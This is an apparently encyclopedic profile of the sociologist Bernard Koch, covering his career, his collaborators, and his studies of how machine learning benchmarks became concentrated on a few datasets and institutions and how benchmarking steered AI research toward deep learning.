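# Bernard Koch: career and research in the sociology of science and machine learning

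## Koch's training, posts and collaborators

Bernard Koch is a sociologist at the University of Chicago who studies how scientific fields judge their own research. Koch's main subject is artificial intelligence (AI), where researchers compare their systems by scores on shared tests and rely less than they once did on slower expert review. Koch has also studied heavy metal bands, statistical methods, and how psychologists have dealt with research linking race to intelligence.

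According to the University of Chicago's *Cultural Evolution and Deep Learning*, Koch holds that evaluation influences the direction of science, because what researchers agree to publish and promote affects which projects look worth starting. His main case is why AI researchers stopped exploring other technologies alongside deep learning, the approach behind today's generative AI. Whether deep learning worked better depends on how the field measures success, and Koch suggests that the change from peer review to benchmarks was pivotal.

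### Peer review, benchmarks and deep learning

Sociologists of science study scientists as they would any other social group, asking who gets funding and credit, how reputations grow, and how a community comes to accept a claim as true. While an older study might follow one laboratory for a year, computational social scientists can compile counts from tens of thousands of papers, provided that the records are machine-readable. These counts can show that a whole community picked the same dataset, but not why. Koch combines computational methods with interviews and Bayesian statistics, according to a second profile from the University of Chicago. Bayesian methods start from a range of possible answers and revise the probability of each as data come in.

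In peer review, a journal or conference sends a manuscript to a few researchers who work on similar problems, and they advise the editors whether to publish it. Reviewers can reward whatever they think matters, such as a neat theory or a method others will want to use, but they are slow and often disagree.

A benchmark replaces much of that judgement with a number. It consists of a task, a dataset and a score, which researchers use together to compare machine learning systems (programs that learn from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote). *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) describes the basic method, in which researchers split the data into a training set and a test set, use the training set however they like, then rank their models on the test set. Suppose the task is to name the animal in each of 10,000 test photographs. If the best system so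 far gets 9,000 right and a new one gets 9,200, the new system has the state-of-the-art result, which its builders can report at the start of their paper.

Koch explained the appeal of benchmarks in a 2022 AIhub interview, *The life of a dataset in machine learning research*. He said that for a given task there might be five graduate students who can read a paper, look at the code and judge the contribution in detail, but everybody else can read the score. He also partly credited benchmarks for machine learning's rapid growth over the previous ten years, because researchers could post a paper online and point to its result without waiting for reviewers or for agreement on theory.

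According to *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, critics of benchmarks argue that fixed test sets narrow what researchers aim for and that competition encourages people to game the score. This complaint is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less trustworthy once people compete on it. Researchers can also overfit to a benchmark by tuning their models so closely to one set of data that the models do worse on new data.

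Deep learning is machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, and training adjusts the strength of the connections until the outputs improve. Deep learning has been very successful, but it needs a great deal of data and computing power, its workings are hard to interpret, and it can amplify social biases. Koch finds the puzzle interesting partly because of these drawbacks, since one might have expected a field with such problems to keep pursuing some alternatives.

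### Doctoral work at UCLA

Koch trained in sociology at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). UCLA's *Graduate Honors* page lists Koch's Graduate Research Fellowship from the US National Science Foundation (NSF) under the academic year 2017–2018. The NSF gives these fellowships to students rather than laboratories, so recipients have some freedom over what to study. It usually makes 2,750 awards from more than 12,000 applications, according to Georgia Tech's *Ph.D. Students Earn NSF Graduate Fellowships Through Responsible Computing*, an article about other winners.

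Koch's project was titled "Beyond Citation Counts: Evaluating and Predicting Scientific Impact through Citation Usage". A citation count, the number of later papers that refer to a given paper, is the standard quick measure of scientific influence. It is crude because an author may cite a paper to build on it, to attack it, or just to show they know of it. So Koch was interested in how scientists measure worth before becoming interested in AI benchmarks.

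Koch turned that interest to machine learning with a second NSF award, a doctoral dissertation research improvement grant from the agency's Science of Science programme, announced by Koch in August 2021. UCLA lists it as a joint award with Jacob Foster, Koch's adviser, for a project called "Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of Benchmarking in Machine Learning Research". In a call for applications under the programme's earlier name, Science of Science and Innovation Policy, the NSF expected to make at most five such grants in a year.

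The NSF also sponsored *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021), which Koch wrote with Foster and two other colleagues. The paper studies how machine learning researchers use datasets. It won a best paper award at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences and an unusual place for a graduate student in sociology to gain recognition. Koch was "frankly shocked (and delighted)" by the response, and he then received invitations from well outside sociology.

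In January 2022 Koch taught a month-long introduction to computational social science at Colby College in Maine. That March, Apple University, the company's internal training arm, invited Koch and Foster to talk about the dataset study. Koch interned with Spotify's research group that summer and received the doctorate in 2023.

### Jacob Foster and the choice of research problems

Foster chaired Koch's master's committee in 2018 and his doctoral committee from 2020, and has co-authored much of Koch's work since. Foster trained mainly in physics before moving to sociology, according to his 2023 curriculum vitae. He completed a physics degree at Duke University in 2003, with a thesis on physics with two time dimensions, and won a Duke prize that year for work in literary theory. He then went to Oxford on a Rhodes Scholarship and worked on mathematics under Roger Penrose. In 2010 he finished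 a physics PhD at the University of Calgary on methods for analysing complex networks.

Foster moved from physics to sociology through the study of networks. Physicists treat a network as a set of points joined by links, and the same mathematics applies whether the points are proteins or people. Scientific papers also form a network, with citations as the links. These links have a direction, since a paper from 2010 can cite one from 1990 but not the reverse, and one of Foster's physics papers examined how direction affects a network's structure. From 2010 to 2012, Foster was a postdoctoral researcher in the University of Chicago's sociology department under James Evans, who studies how science produces knowledge. In 2011, they published an article in *Science* on "metaknowledge", or knowledge about knowledge. UCLA hired Foster as an assistant professor of sociology in 2013 and made him a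 full professor in 2023.

Foster's best-known contribution to the sociology of science, at least by prizes, is "Tradition and innovation in scientists' research strategies", a 2015 article in the *American Sociological Review* with Andrey Rzhetsky and Evans. It won the Star-Nelkin Paper Award from the American Sociological Association's section on science, knowledge and technology the next year. The article concerns the choice scientists face between established topics and new ones. Working on an established topic is safer because the methods exist and colleagues already accept that the topic matters. Working on a new one is riskier because the project may fail, or may succeed and find no audience.

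A choice that is sensible for one scientist may not be best for the field. If every researcher plays safe, for example, good ideas could go unexplored. Foster has studied this conflict several times. He published a 2015 paper with Rzhetsky, Evans and Ian Foster on how to choose experiments to speed up collective discovery, and wrote a manuscript with Carl Bergstrom and the economist Yangbo Song on why scientists chase big problems. The manuscript's subtitle contrasts "individual strategy" with "social optimality".

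Koch's question follows fairly directly from Foster's. If scientists weigh risk against reward, the rules for rewarding them ought to affect how much risk they take. A benchmark is a very explicit rule of this kind. A researcher whose unfamiliar method scores below the current best has little to show, whereas a sympathetic reviewer might still see promise in it. A reviewer might equally dismiss it, so the argument does not by itself show that peer review protects new ideas any better, which would take evidence from actual fields.

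### Northwestern and Chicago

In January 2023 Koch announced a faculty job in sociology at the University of Chicago, and a few weeks later a postdoctoral fellowship at Northwestern University's Kellogg School of Management. Koch did the fellowship first, according to the University of Chicago's *Bernard Koch* profile, then moved to Chicago, where Koch is an assistant professor.

At Kellogg, Koch went to work with Dashun Wang, who directs the Center for Science of Science and Innovation, according to Northwestern University's *Faculty Directory*. Wang (2024) describes the science of science as an attempt to apply scientific methods and curiosity to science itself. Researchers in the field use models to look for regularities in large databases of papers, careers and grants. The field overlaps with the sociology of science but includes more physicists and uses fewer interviews. Wang, a physicist,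 received a doctorate from Northeastern University in 2013 with a thesis on statistical physics and big data.

In a 2019 paper, Wang, Lingfei Wu and Evans argued that large teams develop existing science while small teams disrupt it. Wang has also published on hot streaks in careers and on what happens to scientists after an early setback. A 2019 study of citation patterns in AI research, written with Morgan Frank, Manuel Cebrian and Iyad Rahwan, bears directly on Koch's subject. In 2023, Wang's group released SciSciNet, a large open dataset for other researchers who study science.

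Koch's adviser, Foster, had been a postdoc under Evans in the Chicago department that later hired Koch. Evans has also written with Wang. While at Chicago in 2013, Foster co-taught a course called "Do Ideas Evolve?", a title that also fits Koch's research on culture.

Koch meanwhile remained active in machine learning. In May 2023 he joined a panel at Microsoft Research Asia on the future of large language models (the systems behind chatbots) in research and education, and the MIT Sloan School of Management invited him to speak in a seminar series that autumn. In May 2024 he helped to organise a workshop on data-centric machine learning at ICLR, another of the field's big conferences. Data-centric researchers try to improve the data that models learn from, while most machine-learning researchers work on the models. Four days after the workshop, Koch gave a talk on the history of benchmarking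 at Nuffield College, Oxford.

People who study a field from outside don't usually organise workshops in it. Doing so gives them access and makes technical mistakes less likely. It also means Koch has taken a side, if mildly, on whether machine learning should pay more attention to its data, which readers of the work on benchmarks may want to bear in mind.

### Collaborators

Two of Koch's regular co-authors came from Foster's group or its projects. One of them, David Peterson, was a postdoctoral researcher under Foster from 2020 to 2022 and then became an assistant professor of sociology at Purdue University, according to Foster. Peterson and Koch work together on the history of benchmarking. They developed the distinction between "organic" evaluation, which is slow and decentralised and draws on many values, and "formal" evaluation, which is standardised and relies on one or a few measured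 values.

Daniele Silvestro has worked with Koch on models of how cultural forms appear and die out. They wrote a 2020 paper on diversification in technological systems with Foster and three others. Its first author, Erik Gjesfjeld, was another of Foster's postdocs and had previously held a fellowship at an archaeological institute in Cambridge. Koch, Silvestro and Foster later applied the evolutionary approach to metal music. In this work, Koch is interested in the theory of how ideas compete for people's time and attention, and in building statistical models that can detect such competition in real data.

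Koch and Foster wrote the 2021 dataset study with Alex Hanna and Denton. None of the four specialised in natural language processing, the branch of machine learning that deals with text. Koch told AIhub that they were therefore hesitant to interpret their finding that researchers in that branch create new datasets more often than other groups do.

Koch's collaborators on methodological work included Pablo Geraldo Bastías, a fellow doctoral student at UCLA whose committee Foster co-chaired. With four others, they wrote a guide to using deep learning for questions of cause and effect. The University of Chicago's account of Koch's research also lists Aaron Panofsky, Kushan Dasgupta and BJ Moses-Rosenthal as collaborators. That research includes work on how and why journals publish discredited claims about race and heredity.

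## Counting the datasets that researchers use: the 2021 study

In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch, Denton, Hanna and Foster counted which datasets machine learning researchers used from 2015 to 2020. Critics had already audited individual datasets and found, for example, that many mostly showed white, male and Western people. The four authors described their paper as the first quantitative analysis of benchmarking across the field.

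They asked how far task communities (the researchers who work on one task, such as face recognition) concentrate on particular datasets, and whether that changed over time. They also asked how often these communities borrow datasets made for a different task, and which institutions make the datasets that most researchers use.

### The records

The data came from Papers With Code, Facebook AI Research's public catalogue of machine learning papers, datasets and scores. Anyone could add a task or a result, and software then searched for other papers that used the same dataset. On 16 June 2021, Koch and his co-authors downloaded records of 4,384 datasets and 60,647 papers.

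The software could log a use just because a dataset's name appeared several times in a paper, so the authors dropped any use where the paper and the dataset shared no task label. They also dropped datasets that only their creators had used. Some of the most popular datasets had no task label, including ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, so two of the authors labelled the 90 most used unlabelled datasets by hand. They left out the other 550, which accounted for about a tenth of all uses.

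For the first two questions, the authors kept only broad tasks, such as image generation, and ignored the narrower ones listed under them. They also left out the smaller half of the broad tasks because the study's measures are unreliable in small samples, which left 133 task communities. The second sample is smaller than the first because the authors could only tell what a dataset was originally for if a paper had introduced it.

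| Question | Datasets | Dataset usages | Tasks | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration within tasks | 2,063 | 49,008 | 133 | 26,691 |
| Borrowing between tasks | 960 | 33,034 | 133 | 20,747 |
| Institutions behind datasets | 1,933 | 43,140 | Not divided by task | 26,535 |

A usage is one paper using one dataset, so a paper that tests a model on three datasets counts as three usages. Koch's July 2023 summary of *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute gives 43,140 as the number of papers, but that is the number of usages in the third sample.

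### Concentration within tasks

The authors measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. It is 0 if a community uses all its datasets equally and approaches 1 as a single dataset takes all the use. If $x_i$ is the number of times a community used dataset $i$, and there are $n$ datasets, then

$$G = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}|x_i - x_j|}{2n\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i}$$

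The numerator adds up the differences between every pair of datasets, counting each pair in both directions. Suppose a community used four datasets 70, 10, 10 and 10 times. Three pairs differ by 60 and the other three differ by 0, so the numerator is 2 × 3 × 60 = 360. The denominator is 2 × 4 × 100 = 800, which gives a Gini of 0.45. The formula gives values that are too low when there are few datasets, so the authors multiplied the result by $n/(n-1)$. In this example, that factor is 4/3 and the corrected Gini is 0.60.

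The median task community in 2020 also had a Gini of 0.60. The authors compared this with South Africa, which had the most unequal incomes in the World Bank's figures, at 0.63.

The median could have risen simply because communities had grown or aged, so the authors fitted a regression that accounted for each task's size, age and usual level of concentration. For a task of average size and age, the model predicted that the Gini would rise by 0.113 from 2015 to 2020. In the four-dataset example, that rise would take the leading dataset from about 62 of every 100 uses to 70. The rise was weaker in larger communities. It was also weaker in natural language processing, where even the direction of the trend depended on how the authors set up the model.

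Koch has described the result as communities using fewer and fewer datasets, which is a little stronger than the Gini coefficient can show. The coefficient measures how unevenly a community uses its datasets, however many there are. If the example had six more datasets with one user each, the corrected Gini would rise from 0.60 to 0.79, although the leading dataset's share would fall from 70% to 66%. Some of the rise in the study could therefore come from a growing number of datasets that hardly anyone uses. Koch and his coauthors found the same trend with a second measure, Pielou evenness, but rarely used datasets affect that measure in the same way.

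### Borrowing between tasks

To study how researchers borrow datasets from other tasks, Koch and his co-authors compared the task each dataset was made for with the task of the paper using it. ImageNet, for example, was built for recognising and locating objects, but researchers also use it for generating images. For each task community, they calculated the share of papers that used borrowed datasets and, separately, the share of the community's distinct datasets that were made for its own task.

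| Median task community | Use of borrowed datasets | Datasets made for the task |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 57.8% | 62.5% |
| Computer vision | 71.9% | 53.3% |
| Natural language processing | 27.4% | 76.0% |
| Methodology | 74.1% | 52.6% |

The typical community made most of its own datasets but used other communities' datasets more. In image generation, an extreme case, only 7.49% of papers tested models on datasets made for that task. The authors couldn't establish whether borrowing had risen or fallen, since many tasks had no relevant events in a given year.

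Koch suggested a social reason for the pattern in the 2022 interview with AIhub. A researcher may know of a dataset that suits the task better, but a paper looks more legitimate if it reports a score on a dataset everyone recognises, which helps keep the popular datasets in use.

Borrowing a dataset can be sensible, though. Some researchers add new labels to an old dataset to fit their task, while others use it unchanged, and Papers With Code did not distinguish between the two. The percentages therefore don't measure how often researchers tested their models on unsuitable data.

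### Twelve institutions

For the third question, Koch and his coauthors credited each dataset to the institution of the last author on the paper that introduced it. Datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all usages. The Gini coefficient across institutions had risen above 0.80 in recent years.

The authors then repeated the analysis with looser rules that accepted many more of the software's doubtful matches. The number of institutions that accounted for half of all usages fell to nine, led by Princeton, Stanford and Microsoft. The Gini coefficient across institutions rose from 0.38 to 0.80 over 2011–2020.

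This finding overlaps substantially with the first. Koch told AIhub that most of the leading institutions owed their position to one or two datasets, so a single popular dataset could put a university on the list. Growth of the Papers With Code catalogue may also explain part of the trend. The authors adjusted for years in which the catalogue was larger or smaller than its growth trend predicted, but this adjustment can't separate the effect of steady growth from the effect of time.

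### Face recognition

The authors used face recognition to show why concentration might matter outside research. Eight datasets accounted for 72.3% of the face recognition community's dataset usage as of 2021, according to Koch's 2023 summary. Corporations, the US military or the Chinese government had entirely funded four of these datasets, and those four accounted for about a third of usage.

Two of the eight, MegaFace and MS-Celeb-1M, accounted for 14.6% of usage. Koch wrote that their creators withdrew them because they included people's faces without consent, but that few researchers heard about the withdrawals and many kept using the datasets.

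Several of the popular face datasets also had racial and gender biases. Koch worried that an algorithm developed mainly on white and Asian faces could do well on a benchmark and then misidentify Black people when police use it. Borrowed datasets could carry the same problem into other areas, since more than half of image generation papers used datasets from face or object recognition.

### Findings, risks and a proposal

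The authors counted uses of datasets and didn't measure any of these harms. They didn't test whether heavy use of a benchmark had given researchers a false idea of their progress, or trace any wrongful arrest to a particular dataset. In the 2023 summary, Koch called the scientific and ethical risks potential implications, "not empirical findings". The same is true of the suggestion that elite institutions steer the field's agenda through their datasets, and the authors leave the evidence for it to other work.

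Concentration also has harmless causes. A benchmark becomes useful only after enough researchers have tried it to learn whether its scores mean anything. Large datasets are expensive, and some need material that few institutions hold, such as medical records or logs from self-driving cars. It is impossible to tell from the counts alone how much of the concentration has these causes.

Papers With Code also had gaps. Koch and his colleagues looked up 46,774 papers from ten leading conferences and found 58.9% of them there. Coverage was much better for 2020 than for 2015. The papers they found had received 89.3% of the citations, so the missing ones were mostly little cited. This is fairly reassuring about popular datasets, but less so about rarely used ones. The researchers also could not check whether the catalogue had missed some dataset uses in the papers it included.

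The authors mainly proposed funding people at less wealthy institutions to make high-quality datasets. They welcomed NeurIPS's new track for datasets and benchmarks but doubted that rewarding dataset papers would be enough when so many datasets already went unused. Koch told AIhub that a really good dataset can cost millions of dollars and governments and companies should direct grants to non-elite and non-American institutions. Koch also wanted researchers to explain why their dataset suits their task.

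More funding might not solve the problem. It should help if researchers ignore new datasets because the datasets are poor quality. But if they ignore them because reviewers only recognise the famous names, even a well-made dataset from a little-known university could go unused. The study can't distinguish between these explanations. Koch's praise for high-status venues that give good datasets visibility partly addresses the second.

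### Reception

The paper won a best paper award in the datasets and benchmarks track, which was then in its first year. Koch thought it was well received because most machine learning researchers already suspected the result and liked having numbers for it. An article in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, cited the study and noted that few publicly released datasets become widely used.

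The Mozilla Foundation's *Internet Health Report 2022*, which lists Koch and Hanna among its contributors, brought the finding about institutions to a wider audience. It stated that more than half of the datasets used for benchmarking came from twelve institutions in the United States, Germany and Hong Kong. This is a mistake, because the study's figure was for usages. Those institutions made a small number of datasets that a great many people used.

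### Later measurements

Koch wrote in 2023 that it would be interesting to see how dataset diversity had changed since the study. That has become harder to find out because Papers With Code has closed. Meta, Facebook's parent company, shut it down on 24 or 25 July 2025, according to CodeSOTA's *Papers with Code · Shutdown record*. It had joined Facebook six years earlier with a promise to stay a "neutral, open and free resource", as López-Moreno, Kim and Dolores-Cuenca (2026) recount in *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible*.

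Some of the old records, including score tables and links between papers and code, survive in the *paperswithcode Archive* of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, but López-Moreno and colleagues think the loss cannot be fully recovered. In May 2026 Niels Rogge of Hugging Face launched a new site under the old name. It had about 3,000 evaluation results after a week, according to Rogge's *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features* (2026). Koch and colleagues published their data and code, so others can still check the 2021 results, but extending them past mid-2025 would require a new data source.

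Researchers have kept making benchmarks. *Harder Than the Task* (2026) used a language model to sort about 66,000 papers from six leading conferences held between 2023 and 2026, and classified 6,181 of them as mainly introducing a new benchmark, dataset or test environment. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) found that ImageNet's use peaked in 2022, while datasets that test reasoning grew quickly. Many datasets still have few users. *We Need Improved Data Curation and Attribution in AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025) reports that 83% of datasets on Hugging Face had fewer than a hundred downloads in 2024. However, many uploads there were never meant as benchmarks.

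The nearest thing to an update on institutions is by Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez (2025), in *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem*. They scored each benchmark in a registry of language model benchmarks by its citations and its popularity on the code-sharing site GitHub, then divided the score among the institutions of the benchmark's authors. Three of 424 institutions held nearly half of the total. The Gini was 0.89, although a robustness check in the same paper starts from 0.675. Concentration may have fallen slightly over time, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no change. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 2021 figures, because a citation or a GitHub star doesn't mean that anyone tested a model on the benchmark.

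Cebrian and colleagues also built a simulation in which researchers prefer popular benchmarks and occasionally publish new ones. Even a low rate of new benchmarks broke up the concentration. The two studies measured concentration differently, which may explain why Koch found that it rose while communities were busy making datasets. The simulation used the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of each benchmark's share. In the earlier example, adding six datasets with one user each lowers this index from 0.52 to 0.46 but raises the Gini.

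The same difficulty appears in research on geospatial models, which learn from satellite images and other data about the Earth. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) reports a Gini of 0.51 across roughly 400 benchmarks, with no steady rise after 2023. Its authors complain that benchmark use is too little concentrated for anyone to tell which model is best. Of the papers they examined, 35% used none of the ten most popular benchmarks, and the number of benchmarks that appeared in only one paper grew from 13 in 2022 to 98 in 2025.

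## Interviews and archives: how benchmarking changed AI research

In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) studied the history of AI research from 1956 to 2021 to find out why machine learning researchers came to depend on benchmarks, which the dataset counts could not show. They concluded that the field progressed fastest after researchers let outsiders choose their problems and set narrow tests of success, and largely because they did so. They also argued that this left the field committed to a single approach, deep learning.

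Koch and Peterson interviewed 45 people. Many leading figures of early AI had died, so for that period they spoke to people who had earned doctorates in those figures' groups. For later periods they interviewed officials who had introduced the first benchmarks at DARPA, the US military's research agency, and at NIST, the federal standards institute. They also interviewed company researchers and critics of deep learning, and read the archived papers of Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of AI at Stanford.

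To check what they heard, they searched 90,000 papers from 14 leading AI venues for keywords related to five approaches. They then used LiteRate, a statistical method Koch helped to develop, to estimate how quickly papers on each approach appeared. The papers date from 1993 to 2018, starting six years after DARPA's first contest. The papers can show how rival methods fared under benchmarking, but the account of what benchmarking replaced comes from interviews and archives.

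### Organic and formal evaluation

Koch and Peterson's argument depends on a distinction between organic and formal evaluation. Organic evaluation continues after peer review, as researchers across the field decide over months or years whether to build on a paper. They weigh many epistemic values (qualities that make a contribution good), such as novelty, simplicity, cost and explanatory power. In formal evaluation, a central body sets a standard test that measures one or a few values and gives immediate results.

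Most sciences use both debate among scientists and formal evaluation. Microbiologists may argue for years over a theory of how a bacterium behaves, but a treatment based on that theory has to pass a clinical trial. Formal evaluation helps funders and other outsiders who need a clear answer, but it takes some control away from the scientists, since whoever designs the test decides what counts as progress.

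Koch and Peterson argue that AI research is unusual because formal evaluation came to dominate the whole field, including what would be basic research in other fields. They call the result an epistemic monoculture, a field organised around one approach, one dominant value and a handful of organisations. They compare it to farming, where growing a single crop can be very productive but reduces biodiversity.

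### Rival schools without an agreed test

AI became a field at a 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College, and its founders soon took different approaches. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon tried to imitate human problem-solving. John McCarthy wanted machines to reason by formal logic, while Marvin Minsky expected intelligence to emerge from many limited parts interacting. All four worked with symbols and explicit rules. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built early neural networks instead, and in 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert published a proof that these simple networks couldn't solve certain easy problems.

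According to Koch and Peterson, the schools had no way to settle their disagreements. Some researchers valued resemblance to the brain and others valued mathematical rigour, but nobody understood the brain well enough for resemblance to resolve many disputes. Computers were also too weak for realistic tests, so researchers demonstrated their programs on toy problems, such as moving virtual blocks. Programs that solved these rarely worked on harder problems, where the number of possibilities grew exponentially.

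DARPA, the main funder, did little to force a decision. It gave MIT $2.2 million in 1963 and for decades gave a few elite groups large grants with few conditions. Its programme managers often lacked the expertise to judge the work. A history that DARPA commissioned describes them watching for nervous speakers and for the reactions of other grant holders.

In the 1980s companies invested heavily in expert systems, which draw conclusions from rules that specialists and engineers enter by hand. These could fail badly when nobody had entered a relevant rule. One medical system diagnosed a man with a disease of the female reproductive system. Funding and jobs then became scarce, in what researchers call an AI winter.

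### The speech recognition contests

In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA programme manager with a small budget, proposed a contest in speech recognition. Teams would build programs to transcribe recordings the teams hadn't worked with before, and the team whose program got the most words right would win the grant. Every team had to share its methods.

Charles Wayne, who had come to DARPA from the National Security Agency, ran the first contest in 1987 with two entries. Carnegie Mellon University entered a rule-based system. BBN Technologies entered a hidden Markov model, which uses probabilities learned from recordings to work out which words most likely produced a series of sounds. The hidden Markov model won narrowly. Five more teams joined the next year, and the hidden Markov model beat the rule-based system easily.

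Linguists had dismissed hidden Markov models as "dumb engineering", according to John Makhoul, who helped build BBN's entry. The score was crude because it ignored how much each word mattered to the sentence, but two contests did more to settle the argument than years of debate had. Other groups, including researchers in computer vision and information retrieval, began to hold contests. A state-of-the-art result gradually became necessary, though not sufficient, for publication at the main machine learning venues.

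The 2025 paper *The Benchmarking Epistemology* supports Koch and Peterson's emphasis on DARPA, crediting the agency with the authority and money to make shared tests the norm, but it cites their work, so it is not fully independent. Benchmarking also had origins outside DARPA's contests. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, gives much of the credit to David Aha, a graduate student who created a public repository of datasets. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt dates the first benchmarks to the late 1950s and their popularity to the late 1980s.

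Accounts also differ on the role of contests in the AI winter. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) links to the preprint but says the 1987 contest helped cause the winter, which was followed by 25 years of waning interest. Koch and Peterson write that the winter had already begun and that the contests helped the field recover.

### ImageNet and the turn to deep learning

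For about 25 years after the first contest, machine learning researchers pursued several approaches at once. Decision trees, for example, were easy to interpret, and support vector machines had attractive mathematical guarantees. Support vector machines separate examples into categories by drawing the widest possible boundary between them. Neural networks revived in the 1980s but had fallen out of favour by the early 2000s because they were slow and difficult to train.

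That changed with the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs had to identify the objects in photographs. A neural network called AlexNet won with an error rate more than ten percentage points below its nearest rival's. Its design closely resembled that of a network from 1989. The main difference was that its builders trained it on graphics chips, which let them use 60 million adjustable parameters instead of about 10,000. They also had 1.3 million labelled images to train it on.

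Koch and Peterson found that publication on deep learning rose sharply in 2013. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) also treats 2013 as the first year of the shift, but bases that date on AlexNet's reputation, so it doesn't independently confirm the timing.

### From accuracy to monoculture

The causal argument starts with accuracy becoming the main value. Before 2012, other values still counted. Reviewers expected learning curves, which plot a model's accuracy against the number of training examples, so a researcher could get credit for a method that learned from little data. Efficiency or simplicity also mattered in the leading theories of machine learning. Over time, tables that listed only accuracy largely replaced the curves.

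Researchers could then raise accuracy dependably by training larger networks on more data. Koch and Peterson argue that this made small improvements to the leading method the safest career choice. This part of their argument builds on Foster's 2015 work on how scientists weigh safe and risky topics. A principal scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that adding data and computation guaranteed at least some improvement, whereas an intellectual breakthrough was unpredictable.

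Scaling also shifted power to companies. Google and Facebook already had huge amounts of user data and the computers to process it. According to Koch and Peterson, the US government spent more than $6 billion on AI research in 2022, while Google, Microsoft and Meta spent at least $20 billion. The companies had less reason to explore riskier alternatives, and academics came to rely on them for money, trained models and computing power. Koch's 2021 finding that popular datasets were concentrated in elite institutions is part of the evidence for this shift.

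As deep learning spread, theory and peer review also lost influence. At NeurIPS in 2017, Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht received an award for older work and compared deep learning to alchemy in their speech. Yann LeCun, who had designed the 1989 network, replied that rejecting a method because nobody could yet explain it was like looking for lost keys under a street light when you had dropped them elsewhere. Koch and Peterson see a strength of monoculture here, because researchers who all accept accuracy as the goal can proceed without waiting for a theory.

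### Progress and its costs

Koch and Peterson think AI is a strong counterexample to the assumption, often made by sociologists and policymakers, that science needs researchers who are free to explore. Researchers came closer to the field's original dream of general AI by working on commercial tasks than they had by theorising about the mind. In his research summary at the University of Chicago, Koch goes further and asks whether effective science needs peer review at all.

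The drawbacks of benchmarking come from what accuracy does not measure. A large model's decisions are hard to explain, which makes its social biases harder to correct. Large models also use a lot of electricity, and companies gather training data in ways that can violate people's privacy or use creative work without permission.

Structural biologists had already turned predicting the shapes of proteins into a regular contest with clear scores, and Google DeepMind's program AlphaFold effectively solved that task. But an accurate prediction of a protein's final shape does not explain how it folds. Biologists can now build on the predictions or keep looking for the explanation, and Koch and Peterson expect other sciences to face similar choices. They do not think anyone can say whether a monoculture is better or worse overall than basic science at producing knowledge.

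### How well the argument holds up

Benchmarks alone cannot explain why one method took over, because several methods coexisted under them for 25 years. Koch and Peterson recognise this, and say that limited data and computing power kept the methods roughly level on accuracy while reviewers and theorists still rewarded other strengths. In their account, benchmarks prepared the field for the takeover, and cheap parallel processing and large datasets then triggered it. It is hard to tell how much the preparation mattered, since researchers might have adopted such an accurate method anyway.

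In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), a collection of interviews, the machine learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson says that deep learning carried a stigma and that the field might have taken many more years to embrace it without ImageNet. His account supports the link between benchmarks and deep learning but complicates the claim that benchmarking is inherently conservative. In both 1987 and 2012, a contest helped an unfashionable method defeat a favoured one. Benchmarking seems to be conservative only while the leading method still has easy gains to offer, as deep learning did after 2012.

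Koch and Peterson write that older alternatives to deep learning "effectively faded away after 2013", but their estimates show publication on them staying roughly flat while the field grew. If researchers publish 100 papers a year on one method while the field grows from 1,000 papers a year to 4,000, the method's share falls from 10% to 2.5%. That is a real loss of standing, and *Should attention be all we need?* (2022) draws on earlier work to describe a similar shift around 2015. But a falling share doesn't show that deep learning took researchers away from other methods, because many of the newcomers might never have joined the field without it. The counts would also miss work that moved outside the 14 venues they cover.

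The largest gap is that Koch and Peterson have no comparison field, either one where researchers adopted benchmarks but kept several approaches or one that narrowed without benchmarks. The OECD's *Is there a narrowing of AI research?* offers two explanations that could apply with or without benchmarks: economies of scale, which favour whatever large companies already do, and collective choice problems, in which decisions that suit each researcher leave the field with too little variety. Both are compatible with Koch and Peterson's explanation, but a single history can't show how much each contributed.

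### Hardt's scientific case for benchmarks

Hardt accepts most of the criticisms of benchmarks and asks why benchmarks worked anyway. In the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems essay, he answers that model rankings carry over between datasets much better than scores do. A model's accuracy on one dataset is a poor guide to its exact accuracy on another, even a similar one, but a model that beats another on ImageNet usually beats it on other datasets too. Researchers tested this with ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images made as unlike ImageNet as possible except in size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

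Hardt's evidence makes it unlikely, at least for image recognition, that the rankings were accidents of one dataset that misled the field for a decade. But Hardt and Koch can both be right, because these tests compare only accuracy. They show that researchers could identify the more accurate model, but a less accurate one might still have been more useful because people could understand it or run it cheaply.

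Hardt is less confident about benchmarks for large language models. Developers train these models on much of the internet, so a high score may reflect better preparation for the test. Many benchmarks also combine dozens of tasks into one ranking, and adding a weak model to the comparison can change the order at the top. New tests also become harder to find as models become more capable than the people who evaluate them. In 2024, Koch and Peterson noted one response, which was that websites had begun to rank models by asking users which of two answers they preferred. Users can weigh many values when they choose, as in organic evaluation, but nobody knows which ones they weigh.

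### Progress within deep learning

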